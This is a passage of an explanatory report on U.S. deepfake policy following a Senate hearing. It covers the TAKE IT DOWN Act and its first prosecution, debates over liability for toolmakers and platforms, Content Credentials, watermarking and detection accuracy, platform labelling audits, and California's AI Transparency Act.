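The Senate passed the bill two weeks after the hearing, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again on February 13, and the House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on May 19. The criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up their removal procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

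The joint letter had also urged Congress to pass the SHIELD Act, which would have made it a federal crime to share real intimate images without consent. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. The TAKE IT DOWN Act serves much of the same purpose, since it covers real images as well as fakes.

The first person convicted under the new law was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who had harassed former partners and other women. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio said in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Cole reports that he made more than 700 images, including sexual images of boys from his community, and posted them on a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

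In September 2026 a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. That sentence is weak evidence of how severely courts will punish deepfakes alone, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows two or three years for publishing an image. His case still shows a use for the federal law, because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes.

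In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized the domains of websites that published fake nude and sexual images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

The FTC began enforcing the platforms' duties on May 19, 2026, as Mondaq reported, and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report a platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if it had not removed an image or responded within 48 hours. Neither the letters nor the guidance imposed a fine. The rule's success will depend on whether the agency, whose staff Brookman considered far too small, pursues sites that ignore its warnings.

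### Who should pay?

Sullivan asked the witnesses whether the consequences should fall on the person who made a deepfake, the AI company or the social media platform. He believed in deterrence, including prison, and feared that spreading responsibility across so many parties let all of them ignore it.

Farid wanted to hold businesses responsible at every stage. A developer advertises a tool that removes women's clothes from photos, Google shows it in search results, and Visa and Mastercard handle the payments. Social networks then host harmful content and recommend it to more users because it earns them money. Farid wanted to make all this "bad for business", and noted that payment companies had already forced change by cutting off Pornhub, which hosted abusive images, and Backpage, which enabled sex trafficking.

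Farid also blamed the people who release the underlying technology. Researchers at his university had published pix2pix, open-source software that could turn a daytime scene into a night-time one. Others soon used it to build DeepNude, an app that made clothed women in photos appear nude. Farid thought the researchers should have foreseen this. Stability AI released the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, without safeguards, and its founder said users were responsible for using it ethically and legally.

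Farid did not think a 12-year-old should go to jail for using a tool that adults had made and promoted, but he wanted some other consequence. He also said that everyone involved in child sexual abuse material should go to jail, from the perpetrator to the company hosting it. These positions conflict in a case like Westfield, where both the victims and the boys who made the images were children. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no exception for young offenders, although federal courts generally handle them under separate juvenile procedures. Mani called fear of jail the biggest protection but also wanted different treatment for schoolchildren, college students and adult predators.

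Brookman suggested that offering tools that generate intimate images of real people should perhaps be illegal in itself, because he guessed that people would use them for harm 99 times out of 100. The case for banning these tools is stronger than for banning voice cloning, which helps patients and narrators. Ibrahim asked whether social media companies were doing everything technically possible to limit abuse.

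The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to publishers and platforms, but puts no duties on toolmakers or card networks. Minnesota has gone further by banning "nudification" technology. In July 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block that law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology policy blog, condemned nudification apps but thought xAI had a good case because he considered the law far too broad. A ban that also covers general image editors is harder to defend than one limited to products built to digitally undress people.

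Grok shows why a narrow ban might not be enough. Around the start of 2026, users had this general-purpose chatbot make images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed. People have since sued its developer, xAI, over the images, and xAI has sued one of its users, as Techdirt reported. The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct.

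### Section 230 and the NO FAKES Act

Farid and Mani wanted Congress to reform Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. Companies facing lawsuits might then also remove lawful posts, which critics fear will happen under the 48-hour rule too.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a specific duty to remove images quickly, as Mani wanted, and leaves enforcement to the FTC. It does not amend Section 230, which would have been a broader reform. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after a two-year delay, which would give Congress time to agree on a replacement. It is still unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over images made by its own AI.

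Blackburn also mentioned the NO FAKES Act, which she had introduced with colleagues from both parties and presented as help for songwriters and entertainers. It would give everyone, not only performers, a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. People could sue those who make or share unauthorised copies, and platforms would have to remove copies after a notice. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025 with a provision on products designed primarily to make unauthorised copies of specific people. This is close to Brookman's idea of holding toolmakers responsible, but it would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok. At the start of 2026, neither the NO FAKES Act nor the repeal of Section 230 had become law.

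## Labelling and detecting AI-generated media

Hickenlooper began the hearing in front of a poster of an AI-generated picture of a young girl holding a dog after Hurricane Helene. The poster had a label saying that the picture was AI-generated. Without the label, he said, it took training and a close look to notice flaws such as the girl's slightly misshapen left hand.

Most people would probably fail to recognise AI-generated media. Farid's statement to the Senate Commerce Committee describes a study in which people did no better than guessing at telling real faces from AI-generated ones. In a second study, training helped only slightly. Brookman cited research by Nils Köbis and colleagues, who found that people could not recognise deepfake videos but thought they could. This overconfidence supports Farid's refusal to teach people short-lived signs of a fake, such as seven fingers or mismatched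 earrings.

Software can check an image by looking for a mark that its maker added, which Farid called the proactive approach, or, if there is no mark, by searching for traces of AI, which he called the reactive approach.

### Three ways to mark an image

Suppose the company whose generator made the picture of the girl and her dog had marked it in all three ways Farid described to Hickenlooper.

Labelling would start with metadata, which is information stored in the image file alongside the picture. The C2PA standard calls its version of this record a Content Credential. It can show which tool made the image, what edits followed, and whether AI was involved in each step. According to C2PA, it can also include the prompt. The generator also computes a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the image. The company behind the generator then signs the record, including the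 hash, with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with software that supports the standard can check the hash and signature, and see who signed from the company's certificate.

The credential is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and some platforms strip it from uploads. Farid told the senators that people can add metadata as well as remove it. That is true of ordinary metadata, but changing a signed credential invalidates its signature. People can still easily remove the whole credential, so this first measure mostly catches those who do not know or care that it is there.

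Next, the company would add a watermark. The generator alters the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot. Often only the company's own detector can read it. Google's watermark, SynthID, marks images, audio and video from Google's AI tools. Google opened its detector to the public through its Gemini chatbot, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, warns that the detector can struggle with heavily compressed or edited files. The detector also missed an AI image in a photo of a screen. Farid added that a sophisticated attacker can remove a watermark.

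Finally, the company would compute a fingerprint of the picture and store it on its server with a copy of the credential. Farid called this a "digital signature", but it is different from the cryptographic signature on the metadata. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes little when someone compresses or resizes the image. If a copy has lost its metadata and watermark, the company can compute the copy's fingerprint, match it to the stored one and reattach the original credential.

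An attacker cannot remove the fingerprint, because it is not stored in the file. But it helps only if someone submits a copy of the image to the company that made the image, and heavy editing can change the copy's fingerprint so much that it no longer matches. Farid considered each of the three measures weak alone but good in combination, though not "bulletproof".

### What a valid signature proves

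A valid signature shows who issued the credential and that nobody has changed the signed content since, but not that the picture is true. For example, a photographer can sign a genuine photo of a flood and post it with the wrong town's name.

Ibrahim described a more deliberate trick, the rebroadcast attack. A scammer could display the fake girl and dog on a monitor and photograph the screen with a phone that adds Content Credentials. The new file would have a valid signature and an accurate record that a camera took the picture, but the scene would be fake. Ibrahim wrote that Truepic's software can detect this in images. He knew of no method that could detect it in audio with reasonable accuracy, so someone could play a cloned voice aloud and record it as authentic speech. Truepic therefore offers credentials for real recordings only inside closed business systems, where the client treats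 them as one piece of evidence among several.

He told the senators that credentials are not "blind stamps of trust". They are also of little use to a grandparent who answers the phone, because an ordinary call has no file to inspect.

### AI output and camera images

Luján asked whether displaying origin information should remain voluntary. Ibrahim answered that AI companies can automatically mark everything their systems produce, but people who take real photos or videos should decide for themselves whether to add a credential.

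The choice matters to a photographer who wants to hide where she was but may also want proof that her picture is real. Farid's statement describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when people know that any recording could be fake. After a fatal Tesla crash, the victim's family cited a 2016 recording in which Elon Musk said the cars could drive themselves more safely than a person could. Musk's lawyers argued that he was often the subject of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker refused to let famous people disown their statements that way. Ibrahim told a House subcommittee in 2023 that he had seen the same tactic as a diplomat, when critics at the United Nations dismissed real images from conflict zones as fake (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

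Most of Truepic's customers are businesses that need to trust photos from strangers. The credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion use its technology to verify companies that want to buy credit reports. Insurers such as USAA use it for claims, and Sedgwick, which handles product recalls, planned to use it so that owners could prove they have a faulty product. These systems avoid the problem of lost credentials because the business chooses both the app that takes the picture and the software that reads it. Ibrahim gave no figures for how much fraud they prevent.

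Ibrahim acknowledged that the public internet lagged behind. Dating sites, home rental sites and marketplaces where people sell to each other had little financial reason to tell users where pictures came from. Only a month before the hearing, Truepic had produced what he called the first authenticated video with Content Credentials on YouTube. It was also working with the chipmaker Qualcomm to build the technology into smartphones, so that phones could mark both AI images and real photos.

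### Detection after the fact

If an image has no mark, software has to analyze the image itself. Farid told Luján to expect 90 to 95% accuracy "on a good day" for material from phones and social media, in Spanish as well as English. Because most uploads are real, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 items, 1% of them are fake, and a detector correctly identifies 95% of the fake items and 95% of the real ones.

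| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose 1% of one million uploads are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the fake and the real items. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 real items, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. At 90% accuracy, the share falls to about 8%. If 10% of the uploads were fake instead of 1%, about 68% of the flags from a detector with 95% accuracy would be correct.

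In the first case, a platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would therefore remove far more real items than fakes. Labelling those items instead could still do harm, since a false "AI-generated" label on a real video would help anyone who wanted to deny what it showed. The detector is more useful to an investigator with a single recording, who already has reason to doubt it and can look for other evidence.

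Farid said that analysts can usually tell whether media is fake if they have enough time, but he put the half-life of a social media post at 30 to 60 seconds. Most of the people who will ever see a fake may have seen it before anyone checks it. Farid wanted detection to "clean up the mess" left by images without credentials.

### Who will not cooperate

Brookman favoured a legal requirement to label AI-generated media because it would bind companies that want to stay within the law. He conceded in his written statement that scammers do not want to label their fakes, and cited an argument by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that watermarks would not stop disinformation. Scammers' unwillingness matters less if tools mark their output automatically, because the marking does not depend on the user's honesty. Brookman had testified that most scammers use commercial tools.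 If those tools marked everything, scammers would have to remove the marks or find another tool, and some would not bother.

Users of open-source software can delete the step that adds a mark to AI-generated media. Schatz asked Farid in writing how to label media made with such software, and Farid replied that he knew of no obvious solution that people could not easily get around. Ibrahim proposed that social media companies show more of the content that has credentials, which he thought they could do "without suppressing anything else". That is doubtful, because promoting some posts in a feed pushes others down. For example, a witness who films an attack on an old phone that cannot add credentials could lose viewers to a company whose camera adds them.

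Partial labelling can also mislead users. Schatz worried that they would assume anything without a label was authentic. Farid agreed that labels could create a false sense of security and called them "necessary but not sufficient". Brookman suggested keeping the label short, with details for those who click on it, and warning people about its limits while few companies take part. The warning is important because users can't infer anything about an image from a missing label until nearly all AI tools add marks and nearly all platforms keep them.

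Ibrahim acknowledged that files lose their credentials when they pass through platforms that do not support the standard. Brookman, when asked, supported requiring platforms to display the information. Ibrahim called it "essential" that platforms pass the information on, but did not ask for a law. Farid suggested that the government could require labels on AI content. He also complained that many of the largest social media platforms had not joined C2PA or its sister initiative. However, Ibrahim's list of C2PA's steering committee included Google, which owns YouTube.

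Nobody at the Senate hearing raised the danger that provenance records could expose people to surveillance. A year earlier, at the House hearing where Ibrahim also testified, Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, had warned that governments or others could misuse provenance to monitor people and stifle free speech. A protester's video could endanger her if its credential recorded her name, or even just her location and the time. Ibrahim's rule that camera users should choose whether to attach a credential partly addresses this, and the standard does not require a name. *C2PA FAQs*, published by the news industry standards body IPTC, describes identity as a separate addition for creators and publishers who want credit for their work. But users would be less free to choose if platforms or courts came to distrust every video without a credential.

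### What platforms do with the marks

Ibrahim told the senators that LinkedIn, YouTube, TikTok and Meta's sites had begun using the standard, with varying levels of commitment. Independent tests have since found uneven results.

In 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Sora had attached Content Credentials to the video, but only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, and YouTube made the notice hard to find, according to PodcastVideos (2025). An Indicator audit of 516 posts, published that October, found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content.

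Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best but still missed some. Those two and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), so the content that LinkedIn and Pinterest missed must have been made with Google's or Meta's tools. Whether a viewer sees a label depends on the combination of AI tool and platform.

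These were easy cases, since large companies had made all the tools. A scammer could pick a tool that adds no marks at all.

YouTube has since added the reactive approach. On May 27, 2026, it began automatically labelling videos when its systems detect realistic AI content that the uploader did not disclose, according to Passionfruit (2026), a marketing company. It also moved the label to a more prominent place. Automatic labelling could catch videos without credentials, but it risks false alarms.

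The coalition's membership has grown faster than reliable labelling. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications of Content Credentials, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. The count does not measure what share of images reach viewers with their credentials intact.

Ibrahim expected the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt the standard in 2025, and the European Broadcasting Union expected approval in 2025 or 2026 (EBU, 2025), but ISO does not appear to have published a final version by late 2026. When ISO put a draft to a vote, ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no, although it thought the technical details were fine and asked for a check of the other standards cited (ASIS&T, *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*). Publication would make the standard easier to cite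 in laws and contracts, but would not oblige any platform to use it.

### The COPIED Act and California's law

The main proposal on provenance in Congress was the COPIED Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024), the version before the senators would have NIST help develop voluntary standards for watermarks, provenance and detection, run competitions to improve the technology and educate the public.

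The bill also contained binding rules, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Cantwell, Blackburn and the New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich reintroduced it on April 9, 2025. According to The Lobby News' *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), the new version would require certain tools for making or altering digital content to let users attach provenance information. It would also ban people from removing or changing that information in some circumstances.

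The word "let" limits what the bill could do about fraud, because a scammer would decline to attach the information, leaving nothing to remove. The rule would be more useful to artists and journalists who want their names to stay on their work. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) still listed the bill's last action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

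California went further. Brookman praised its new law at the hearing as "A.B. 982", apparently a slip, since his written statement cites SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act. The law covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), they have three main duties for images, video and audio:

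- to embed a hidden mark in everything their systems make, showing the company, the system and the time;
- to offer users the option of a visible label;
- to provide a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file.

The hidden mark is added automatically, as Ibrahim had recommended for AI output, so a scammer cannot opt out. The checking tool must not reveal personal information from the provenance record, which partly addresses Gregory's concern. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

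The duties were due to start on January 1, 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, delayed them until August 2. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reported that the state had timed the start to coincide with similar rules in the European Union.

Compliance was poor at first. Ten days later, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported a test of thirteen companies, including the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and found that seven appeared to have no public detection tool. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator. Recognising a company's own images is much simpler than the general detection that Farid had described, because the company can design both the mark and the tool that reads it. A person who finds a suspicious picture may not know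 which company made it, so she might have to try several tools.

AB 853 also extends the law to large online platforms, which from January 1, 2027 must check uploads for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The text of the amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also requires platforms to show users the provenance data they find and forbids them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. These rules would make the promises that Indicator tested legally binding.

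From the same date, the law bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to mark its output. This covers some of the open-source software for which Farid saw no solution, although people can still modify a model after downloading it or get it from a site outside California's jurisdiction. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must give users of new devices the option to embed a hidden record of origin in their pictures and recordings.
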